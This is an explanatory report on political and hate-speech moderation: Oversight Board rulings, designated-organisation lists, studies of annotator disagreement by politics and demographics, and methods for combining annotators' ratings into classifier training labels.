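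The Board recommended that Meta end the ban and remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. The Board said the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation should still apply in those cases.

Some members dissented. Terrorist groups do use the word to honour killers, and some dissenters thought the resulting risk of recruitment justified the ban, even though it restricted expression. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on either the harm from the word or the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. The majority had no better data on harm. It relied on the certain damage to ordinary speech and the lack of research showing a causal link between the word and violence.

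The Board's researchers also reviewed more than 12,000 public posts from after October 2023 that contained the word, and found two that supported Hamas. As with the river slogan, the sample excluded posts that Meta had removed. Nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person, so Meta's written rule did not cover them. The count is therefore stronger evidence against a classifier that flags posts for the word alone than against the rule.

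Meta tested the three signals on real posts from the markets where the word is common. In July 2024 it announced in its *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* that it would adopt the change in full, because the signals caught the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately restricting expression. Meta's classifiers may have kept applying the old rule after its repeal, because they learn from reviewers' past decisions.

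### Posts during the 2024 riots in Britain

In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, and false rumours spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Over the following week, crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) covers three Facebook posts from those days. Users reported all three, and Meta's automated tools left them up.

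One post called on people to smash mosques and burn buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" lived. A person reviewed it only after the Board had selected the case, and Meta then removed it. The other two posts were apparently AI-generated images, and Meta defended leaving them up.

In one image, a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chased fleeing Muslim men. The text gave a time and place for a gathering in Newcastle, with the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough" and the caption "Here we go again". Meta found neither a threat nor a target, but the Board found a clear call to continue the violence. Its reasons were that rioters had already used the hashtag to organise and that "again" could only refer to the riots. The Board accepted that "Enough is enough" alone could be a peaceful statement about immigration.

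The other image showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben. Meta's rules let users accuse particular people of crimes, but not a whole religion. Meta interpreted the image as a reference to the supposed Southport attacker. The Board pointed out that the image showed four men instead of one, a little boy instead of three girls, and London instead of Southport. It concluded that the image portrayed Muslims in general as violent criminals.

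The Board ordered Meta to remove both images and recorded no dissent. Meta complied, but it was only "assessing feasibility" for most of the recommendations, including one for criteria on accusations of criminality in pictures, according to its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025). Meta had meanwhile loosened its rules for text. Since January 2025, its guidance has allowed users to write that a religious group "kill", though not to call the group "killers".

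In each of these rulings, the Board asked whether violence was likely, rather than protecting one political side. It found that Meta removed too much in the Iran and "shaheed" cases and too little in the British case. The Board has also allowed harsh opinions about immigration, including a politician's comments on demographic change, which it called controversial. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) restates in its introduction the principle that incitement should be removed but sharp political criticism should not.

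### The human rights test

The Board judges restrictions on speech by three requirements from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty binds states, but Meta has committed itself to UN principles on business and human rights, and the Board uses the treaty to interpret that commitment.

Legality means that people can find the rule and understand what it forbids. Meta's high-risk list was a problem here because Iranians could not know that heads of state received special protection. A legitimate aim is one that the treaty recognises, such as protecting life or equality, but not sparing people offence. Necessity and proportionality mean that the restriction works, that no milder measure would give the same protection, and that it does not limit expression excessively. The "shaheed" ban failed this part of the test because Meta could remove posts that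 glorified violence without also removing complaints about roads.

Board members rarely dispute that preventing terrorism is a legitimate aim. Their dissents concern proportionality, where the test lists what to consider but not how much weight to give each consideration. Meta objects on practical grounds, arguing that moderators who handle enormous volumes of posts need "bright-line" rules, which inevitably remove some harmless speech. The Board accepts this in principle. Its own method for judging incitement, which shows how much information a fuller judgment needs, uses six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on when advocacy of hatred amounts to incitement.

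| Factor | Evidence in the cases | Can a classifier see it in the post alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political context | Protests in Iran, a week of riots in Britain | Rarely |
| Status of the speaker | An ordinary user, an account known for anti-immigrant falsehoods | Only from a name or logo |
| Intent | Hashtags calling for a ceasefire, a caption criticising hijab laws | Partly, from the surrounding words |
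| Content and form | "Smash mosques", a cartoon | Yes, if the model can also interpret images |
| Extent of dissemination | About 8 million views, fewer than 1,000 views | No |
| Likelihood and imminence of harm | An attempt on Rushdie's life, attacks on hotels already under way | No |

A platform could give its classifier some of the missing information, such as the date, the account's history and the number of views. A guard model usually has less context. If a user asks an AI assistant for a protest banner reading "marg bar Khamenei", nobody has seen the banner yet, and the guard model may have no information about who will carry it or where.

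The Board's remedy for "shaheed" partly avoids this problem by replacing a judgment about context with features a model can detect. An image classifier can find a rifle, and a text classifier can find the name of a listed attack. The exceptions are harder to detect because news reports about a dead militant often show him armed, so a rifle can appear in either a tribute or a report. Meta warned that neutral discussion would be difficult to recognise in such posts at scale.

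The majority's position on the river slogan is even harder to build into a classifier. Meta can tell its reviewers to ignore the phrase, but if the posts they removed for praising Hamas often contained it, a trained model may well treat the phrase itself as a sign of a violation, as OpenAI's classifier did with "all immigrants". To prevent this, developers would need to train the model on many acceptable posts that contain the phrase, and test it separately on the phrase alone.

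### Who decides which organisations are banned

Praising or supporting an organisation is a violation only if someone has designated it as dangerous. Meta does not publish its list of designated organisations, but the most serious tier is at least as extensive as three US government lists: foreign terrorist organisations, "specially designated global terrorists" and drug kingpins. According to the Oversight Board, Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022, with criminal groups the largest category, and used its process for removing entities from the list fewer than ten times.

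A company that borrows a government's list does not have to investigate armed groups on several continents, and it can point to an outside authority when a group complains. Such complaints can reach court, as when CasaPound, an Italian far-right movement, sued Facebook in Rome. But the company also adopts that government's foreign policy. Under criteria Meta adopted in January 2024, it will not consider removing a group from its own list of banned organisations while the group is still on one of the US lists, even if the group has given up violence.

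Governments change their lists of terrorist organisations. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that overthrew the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, was on the United States' list of foreign terrorist organisations until Washington revoked its designation in July 2025. A Syrian who celebrated the group's arrival in Damascus that December was praising a designated terrorist organisation, but by the following August the same words would have referred to a group no longer on that list.

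The British protest group Palestine Action is an example of a disputed listing. It has damaged property belonging to arms companies that it links to Israel, and in June 2025 its activists sprayed paint into the engines of military aircraft at an air base. The government banned it under the Terrorism Act 2000 from 5 July 2025. Police then arrested more than 2,000 people, most for holding signs with the words "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." In February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban was unlawful, but left it in force pending an appeal. After the ruling, a classifier that followed the official list and one that followed the court's reasoning would have given the same sign opposite labels.

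Meta names three lists as a basis for its own, and none of them is British. But it can still block a post in one country to comply with local law, as it did with the river slogan in Germany. A post about Palestine Action could therefore be unavailable in London but visible in Dublin.

Antifa is also difficult because the name covers both a loose movement and particular groups. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order designating Antifa a domestic terrorist organisation. US law has no formal list of domestic terrorist organisations, and the order did not make it a crime to belong to Antifa or praise it. In November 2025 the State Department designated four European groups, including Germany's Antifa Ost, as foreign terrorist organisations. Antifa Ost is therefore on the lists that Meta borrows, but the September order did not put American activists on any of them. A classifier that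 receives only "Antifa are heroes" cannot determine whether the author means Antifa Ost, local counter-protesters or the people who fought Mussolini.

### Membership, praise, reporting and opposition to a ban

A classifier that looks for the name of a banned organisation will treat very different statements alike. The table compares four such statements under British law while a ban is in force, and under Meta's rules, assuming the group is in Meta's most serious tier.

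| Statement | British law | Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a member of the group" | A crime | Prohibited |
| "I support the group" | Can be a crime | Probably removed as a positive reference |
| "Police arrested 500 of the group's supporters" | Lawful | Allowed as reporting |
| "Parliament should lift the ban on the group" | Lawful | Should be allowed as political discussion |

Support is the hardest of these to define. In December 2023, Meta replaced its ban on "praise" with one on "glorification", which means defending or celebrating a group's violence or hate. It also began to prohibit "unclear references", including positive references that do not glorify violence, so the policy is not as narrow as the word "glorification" suggests. For a group in the most serious tier, Meta's rule is therefore stricter than the law of the US, whose lists Meta borrows. US law makes it a crime to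 give a foreign terrorist organisation material support, but the Supreme Court held in 2010 that this does not cover independent advocacy.

Opposition to a ban is easily mistaken for support for the banned group because both are expressed in much of the same vocabulary. Some of the people holding the Palestine Action signs may have admired the group, and others may have used the same words to defy a law they considered unjust. Annotators could label "lift the ban" consistently if their instructions gave it as an example of acceptable speech, but they could not learn from any instructions why a stranger wrote "I support Palestine Action".

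Meta has removed news reporting and political commentary by mistake. It took down an Urdu-language newspaper's post about a Taliban announcement on girls' education, and the Board reversed the decision because the newspaper was reporting the news. The Board also reversed the removal of a post that wrongly attributed a quotation to Joseph Goebbels, because the user was making a point about American politics, not praising Nazism.

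### The leaked figure on Arabic content

These mistakes seem to have been very common in Arabic at one time. Politico reported in October 2021 that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, trace this much-quoted figure to internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked.

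That wording could mean that 77% of the removals were mistakes, which is a precision of 23%, or that the system deleted 77% of all the non-violent Arabic posts it checked. The first reading is far more plausible, because under the second, most ordinary Arabic conversation would have disappeared from Facebook. Either way, the figure describes systems from around 2020, not current ones.

No current rate is available. Meta told the Board that it measured accuracy across its whole policy on dangerous organisations, and the Board objected that a system can do well on average but badly on a single word such as "shaheed". Meta has since started measuring different kinds of violation separately, but it does not expect to publish results by language or region. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether its Arabic classifier became more accurate after the "shaheed" ban ended.

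## Who disagrees about harmful speech, and by how much

The Oversight Board's members disagreed about "from the river to the sea", but a few members' views can't show whether disagreement about harmful speech follows politics, race or gender more widely. To find out, researchers ask large numbers of people to rate the same posts and record who gave which rating. Most of these people have been Americans. Their ratings differ by political views, but the direction of the difference depends on the kind of post and the question asked.

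### Early studies of annotators' beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies with US annotators. In one, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words but attacked no group. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, such as the belief that even offensive speech should be free from censorship.

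Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, with a correlation of −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who thought offensive speech should be allowed also gave lower ratings (−0.47), and people who thought hate speech harms its targets gave higher ones (0.53). The strongest predictor was a person's score on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57). That scale counts denial of racial inequality as a racist belief, so it partly measures a political opinion. Annotators' race mattered much less. On average, Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators 3.59.

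Conservatives did, however, find the posts with swear words more offensive than liberals did (0.17). In the second study, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. This study found no significant effect of politics on ratings of anti-Black posts, although racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings. It had far fewer annotators than the first, so it may have missed a real effect. But the large effect in the first study was based on only five posts, which ranged from "Where is white history month?" to "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", so a different five could have produced a different figure.

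Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 US participants each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them. Full agreement would be more common on ordinary posts, because the researchers picked many comments of a kind that had divided people in a pilot study. One very divisive comment mocked someone for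 wanting free college and loan forgiveness, then asked whether they believed that only Black people had been slaves.

The researchers estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, with other traits held constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for people who considered it unimportant. If a non-religious person called 30% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar religious person would call about 44% toxic. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.33 times as high for parents. Conservatives and liberals barely differed (odds ratio 1.02, not statistically significant).

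That last figure compares a conservative and a liberal who are equally religious and both have children or both have none, so the two groups' overall ratings could still differ. If more of the conservatives were religious parents, the model would have attributed their stricter ratings to religion and parenthood instead of politics.

### Finding a comment toxic and wanting it removed

A person can find a comment toxic and still want it to stay up, because asking for its removal also means judging what other people should be able to read. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, including some who had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Ratings of harm also depend on who might suffer it. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people assessed AI-generated images and consistently rated the harm to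 others above the harm to themselves.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) studied demand for removal using 16,221 respondents and 102,463 comments from Kumar and colleagues' data. The comments date from December 2019 to August 2020, and the ratings were public by 2021. For each comment, respondents had chosen between keeping it up, taking it down, and saying that it depended on the context. They chose removal in 15% of the 501,540 ratings.

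Chen and Lee compared people who had judged the same comment. Their estimates come from the 47,553 comments on which respondents disagreed, because a comment on which everyone agreed can't show a difference between groups. On those 47,553 comments, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%. The rate was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 31% for others. Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents wanted removal more often than white respondents. In the paper, the rate is highest for Asian respondents, at 39%, and is 35% for Black respondents, but in the supplement Black respondents have the larger coefficient, so the order of these two groups is uncertain.

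Chen and Lee report the political result only in their supplement. Liberals and independents were both less likely than conservatives to want removal, each with a coefficient of −0.284, so their odds were about 25% lower. If a conservative wanted to remove 33% of the disputed comments, a similar liberal would want to remove about 27%. This gap is larger than the one between women and men. Kumar and colleagues probably found no such gap in the same data because they controlled for religion and parenthood, which Chen and Lee did not.

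The supplement also shows whether each gap arises because one group perceives more toxicity or is more willing to remove it. Each figure in the table compares the first group with the second, and an odds figure of 1 means no difference.

| Groups | Perceived toxicity (difference on a 0–4 scale) | Odds of wanting removal | Odds of wanting removal at the same toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.03 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
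| LGB and other respondents | +0.28 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Black and white respondents | +0.30 | 1.59 | 1.07 |
| Liberals and conservatives | −0.21 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Women rated the comments as no more toxic than men did, but wanted more of them removed. LGB respondents perceived more toxicity, but were less likely to want a comment removed than other respondents who gave it the same rating. Political differences in support for removal came almost entirely from differences in perceived toxicity. A classifier trained on these toxicity ratings could therefore pick up the political differences but would miss the difference between women and men.

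### Simulated moderator pools

Chen and Lee then simulated how the make-up of a moderation team would affect what different groups see. In each run, they drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen make-up, such as 90% men, and took every comment that at least one of them had rated. For each comment, they randomly picked one team member who had rated it and used that person's recorded answer to decide whether to remove it. To measure the effect on women, they calculated the percentage fall in women's average toxicity rating from all the comments to those that stayed up. They ran the simulation 2,000 times for each make-up.

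Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the pool, but by only 12% when men made up 90%. A pool that matched the US population produced reductions of 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. A pool that matched Reddit's moderators, about three quarters of whom are men, produced reductions of 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. LGB users got a smaller reduction than other users until LGB people made up about 40% of the pool, far above their share of the population.

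A fall from 22.5% to 12% is surprisingly large when women and men differ by only three percentage points in how often they want removal. The method probably accounts for part of the fall. Most comments had only five raters, so a woman who moderated a comment was often one of two or three women whose ratings were used to measure how toxic women found it. People tend to remove comments they find toxic, so her decisions would fit the women's ratings partly because those ratings include her own. The overlap is greater for small groups, since only 12% of comments had ratings from two or more Black respondents.

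Chen and Lee also ran a version in which a model predicted how respondents would have judged comments they hadn't rated, which reduces this overlap. With a nationally representative pool, Hispanic users' lead over Black users shrank from at least 13 points in the original version to about 5 at most. The gender result held up better. As the pool went from 10% to 90% women, the difference between women's and men's reductions still moved by 12 points in women's favour. But Chen and Lee had adjusted the model to fit the original ratings, so this is not an independent test.

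The simulation tests only the effect of the pool's make-up, while real moderation also involves rules, appeals and automated review. Respondents gave their own opinions and had no policy to apply. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so a team's make-up would probably matter less when its members follow detailed rules. Chen and Lee also didn't vary the pool's politics, so their simulation doesn't show what a mostly conservative or mostly liberal team would remove.

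### What Democrats and Republicans want removed

In surveys about false claims and hate speech, the political gap is reversed, and Democrats want more removed than Republicans do. For *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (2023), Appel, Pan and Roberts surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each person saw two political headlines, one favorable to each party, with a note that fact-checkers had found them false. Democrats wanted to remove a headline 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to consider removal censorship (65% against 29%).

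The researchers considered three explanations. Partisans might disagree about which headlines are false, protect falsehoods that help their own side, or hold different general views about removal. People did still disagree about the facts, and they rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the note. But among people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Democrats also protected their own side somewhat. They wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited Democrats. Republicans treated both kinds alike. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different views about removal.

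Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* that partisan differences over content moderation remained among people with accurate beliefs about the facts. The parties differed by 30% over removing Holocaust denial, even though it was the only topic on which their factual beliefs converged.

These preferences may change over time. Appel and colleagues cite research from 2009 in which Democrats were keener than Republicans to protect free speech, so a dataset's political slant could depend on the year people labelled it.

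Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, seem at first to contradict all this. In December 2023 they showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of potentially hateful posts, randomly varying the target, the poster's party and position in society, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement. Members of both parties were more likely to remove posts that attacked Black or Jewish people than posts that attacked white people, and both removed more as the language became more severe. Neither party was more lenient toward posts by its own supporters. The clearest difference in priorities was that Democrats, but not Republicans, were more likely to remove attacks on Palestinians than attacks on white people.

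Participants expected more disagreement than there was. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove anti-white posts and underestimated how often they would remove anti-Black ones. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove anti-white or antisemitic posts.

Both findings can be true because the parties can agree on which posts are worst while disagreeing on how many should be removed. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove the same kind of post. Suppose two people rank ten posts from worst to mildest in the same order. If one wants to remove the worst seven and the other only the worst three, they still disagree about four posts.

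A classifier can fairly easily accommodate two people who rank posts the same way but differ in how strict they are, because it could use one set of scores with a different threshold for each person. No threshold can satisfy two people who rank the posts differently, for example because one is more offended by swearing and the other by racist jokes.

The experiment probably overstates how much people agree on real posts, because the descriptions told participants whom the posts attacked and how severe the language was. People often disagree about both when judging contested political speech. For example, a participant who reads that a post attacks Jews doesn't have to decide whether the phrase "from the river to the sea" attacks them.

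The political results make more sense side by side.

| Study | What people judged | Which side was stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Racism of five anti-Black posts | Liberals |
| Sap and colleagues | Offensiveness of five posts with swear words | Conservatives |
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of mixed online comments, with religion and parenthood held constant | Neither |
| Chen and Lee | Removal of the same kind of comments | Conservatives |
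| Appel and colleagues | Removal of false political headlines | Democrats |
| Solomon and colleagues | Removal of hateful posts, from a description | Democrats |

Conservatives may have been stricter in Chen and Lee's analysis partly because of swearing, since participants had labelled about half of the toxic comments as profane. A dataset with less swearing and more racial prejudice might well have reversed the gap with the same annotators. *Who and What?* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers analyse the annotator and the text together. This evidence does not support a general claim that either conservatives or liberals label more speech as harmful.

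### Disagreement within a community

One proposed remedy for biased labels is to recruit annotators from the group that a post concerns. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested how well such annotators agree about reclaimed slurs, which some members of a group use among themselves to express pride or solidarity. They recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, LGBTQ+ and women AI researchers. Each annotator read 100 posts containing a slur historically used against their own group. They judged twice whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

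Agreement was low as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs. When they assumed the author was an outsider, it was about 0.25 for the slurs against gay people and women, but −0.06 for the slur against Black people. That last figure may be misleading, because if almost everyone wants to report almost every post, a few exceptions can push alpha to zero or below even though most answers match.

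Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Interviews suggested that personal history mattered too.

The annotators were few, untrained and connected to AI research, so the exact figures are weak evidence about Black, LGBTQ+ or female users in general. Still, a few dissenting members are enough to show that a community has no single view. Recruiting from the affected group adds knowledge that outsiders may lack, but a majority vote among six Black annotators would still overrule some of them.

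Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For the slur against Black people, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators imagined the author was Black and 0.14 when they imagined the author was an outsider. Perspective receives no information about the author, and it scored these posts much as annotators judged them when imagining an outsider.

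### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

On the disputed comments in Chen and Lee's data, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%. The best guess for either a woman or a man is therefore "keep", so knowing a person's gender wouldn't change the guess. If we assume for simplicity that a random woman and a random man answer independently, only the woman would want removal 23% of the time, only the man would 20% of the time, and they would agree the other 57% of the time.

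Even the stronger correlations that Sap and colleagues found leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The correlation between conservatism and racism ratings was −0.44, which gives 0.19 when squared, so conservatism accounted for about 19% of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts. Assuming that an individual annotator rates posts like the average member of their political group would be what statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

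Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic information helps a model predict individual ratings. They trained a model on ratings from 5,002 participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey, and it learned each person's rating habits from that person's own ratings. They then built versions with extra layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same sizes.

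None of the demographic versions did significantly better than the original model or the random groups. For women's ratings, the F1 score was 62.23 without group information, 62.25 with gender and 62.41 with random groups. The original model already had each person's past ratings, so demographics might still help with a new annotator who has none. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test politics.

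People's attitudes may carry much of the information that makes demographics useful for predicting how they rate toxicity. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted individual toxicity ratings from people's survey answers and demographics. The predictions were about as good when they replaced the real demographics with guesses based on the survey answers.

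The text can matter far more than who reads it. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels. Demographics and unexplained error made up the other 8%. The tweets' share would probably be lower for contested speech alone, because clear-cut tweets increase the differences between tweets. Some group differences were still large within the remaining 8%. Annotators from Africa, for instance, had much lower odds of labelling a tweet sexist.

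Group patterns can recur across datasets even when group membership predicts individuals' ratings poorly. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined ratings that split annotators into opposed camps and found a link with ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tested. A small average difference can also affect many decisions when a classifier applies it to millions of posts. A developer who wants labels that reflect both conservative and liberal views therefore needs ratings from both groups, and age, gender or race is a poor substitute for asking annotators about their politics.

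Developers can rarely check whether a hate speech dataset's labels came mostly from one political side. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of such datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about annotators' demographics. Only three reported annotators' political leanings.

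## Turning many ratings into a training target

Most classifiers train on one target per post, so developers first have to combine the annotators' ratings. On a divisive post, the target depends on who the annotators were and how the developer combined their ratings, so the political make-up of the annotator pool can determine what the classifier learns.

Suppose 100 annotators rate a party's slogan. Sixty belong to political camp A, where 20% call the slogan harmful, and 40 belong to camp B, where 80% do. That makes 12 harmful votes from camp A and 32 from camp B, or 44% of the pool. If the camp sizes were reversed, the figure would be 56%. Now suppose the annotators rate a second post, an ambiguous joke, and about 44% of each camp calls it harmful.

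| Post | Pool | "Harmful" votes in A | "Harmful" votes in B | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | 60 A, 40 B | 12 | 32 | 44% | Safe |
| Slogan | 40 A, 60 B | 8 | 48 | 56% | Harmful |
| Joke | 60 A, 40 B | 26 | 18 | 44% | Safe |
| Joke | 40 A, 60 B | 18 | 26 | 44% | Safe |

The slogan's label changes with the camp sizes, although neither camp changed its mind, while the joke's label stays the same. But in the first pool the two posts have identical totals, so a developer who sees only the totals can't tell a political dispute from a joke that puzzles everyone.

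### Majority vote

Majority vote uses the most common verdict on a post as its hard label. It needs no information about the annotators, and it works very well when there is a right answer and mistakes are random. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

The slogan has no such right answer, and most datasets have far fewer than 100 ratings per post. If 44% of a large population would call the slogan harmful and a developer picks five people from it at random, most of the five will say "harmful" about 39% of the time. Two nearly identical slogans can therefore easily get opposite labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives the example of two sentences that contain the same phrase. If most annotators of one sentence find the phrase offensive and most annotators of the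 other don't, the classifier has to learn from contradictory labels, even if every annotator was consistent.

Majority vote also makes a classifier look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against majority labels, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 when the evaluation took the outvoted annotators into account.

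### Weighting annotators by reliability

Giving careful annotators more weight than careless ones can improve on a simple count, but it requires working out who is careful without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer.

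The Dawid-Skene method starts with a table of the labels each annotator gave to each item. It assumes that every item has one true label and that every annotator has fixed error rates, such as how often that person chooses "harmful" when the true label is "safe". The algorithm then alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes for its software. The E-step uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item. The M-step uses those probabilities to re-estimate each annotator's error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much, and the output is a probability for each label on each item and a set of error rates for each annotator.

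For a single post, the E-step multiplies the odds:

odds of "harmful" = (share of posts that are harmful / share that are safe) × the product, over annotators, of P(this vote | harmful) / P(this vote | safe)

An annotator who clicks at random is equally likely to say "harmful" whatever the true label is. That annotator's likelihood ratio is 1, so the vote has no effect, as a developer would want.

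A consistent minority fares much worse. Suppose 60 raters from camp A and 40 from camp B rate the same 100 posts and, for simplicity, each camp votes as a block. Both camps call 50 posts safe and 20 harmful. Camp A calls the other 30 safe, while camp B calls them harmful.

If the algorithm starts from the majority vote, it labels 80 posts safe and 20 harmful. In the M-step, A's members appear to make no mistakes, while B's members appear to have mislabeled 30 of the 80 safe posts as harmful, an error rate of 37.5%. The E-step then gives B's "harmful" votes less weight, which confirms the starting labels.

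If one member of A calls a new post safe and four members of B call it harmful, a majority vote would label it harmful. To avoid error rates of exactly zero, we can assume that everyone has a 1% chance of any other mistake. The odds that the post is harmful are then (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.99 / 0.375)⁴, or about 0.12. That is a probability of only 11%, so the one rating from A outweighs the four from B. With the camp sizes reversed, A's members would look unreliable instead, because they would seem to miss 30 of 50 harmful posts.

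The model goes wrong because it assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. B's members all "err" on the same 30 posts, which careless people would almost never do, but the model can only treat their votes as errors.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this kind of failure in *NUTMEG* by simulating 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five ratings. The groups held opposite opinions on some items, and annotators sometimes answered at random. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and three later models all recovered the majority's opinions accurately, but they became less accurate on the minority's opinions as the share of divisive items rose.

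Their model, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group and recovered most of both groups' opinions. It was also better at spotting careless annotators than MACE, a widely used reliability model. Its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But a developer has to know or guess who belongs to which group, and small groups need many ratings. Five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions when the minority made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%.

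The simulation suited NUTMEG because every attentive member of a group held the same opinion, which is rarely true of real camps. NUTMEG would probably label the slogan "safe" for camp A and "harmful" for camp B, and treat the 12 members of A who said "harmful" as careless. On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than classifiers trained on majority labels or raw ratings. The difference was not significant on ratings of offensiveness, which is closer to harmful speech.

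### Soft labels

Other researchers stopped looking for a single true label. Their approach, perspectivism, uses individual annotators' ratings to model the perspectives behind them, according to the survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (2024). Its workshop series, NLPerspectives, held the *4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* in 2025. According to Lo and Casola (2025), perspectivist researchers assume that annotators' backgrounds and beliefs explain part of their disagreement.

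The simplest perspectivist method is the soft label. It uses the same votes as majority voting, but the training target is the fraction of votes that were "harmful". The slogan's soft label is 0.44.

A classifier can train on this number with the usual loss function, cross-entropy. If p is the soft label and q is the classifier's prediction, the loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Training adjusts the classifier to lower the loss. The slope of the loss is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. The table compares the slogan's loss under its soft label with its loss under the hard label "safe", which is calculated by setting p = 0 in the loss formula.

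| Prediction q | Loss with soft label 0.44 | Loss with hard label "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

Predicting with certainty that the slogan is safe gives the classifier its lowest loss under the hard label but the highest loss in the table under the soft label.

The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because a classifier learns from many similar posts. If five people rate each of a thousand such slogans, about 39% of the hard labels will be "harmful", and a classifier trained on them will tend to predict about 0.39. But that number depends on the number of raters per post. With 100 raters per slogan, only about 10% of the hard labels would be "harmful", and the classifier would look confident about slogans that still divide people 44 to 56.

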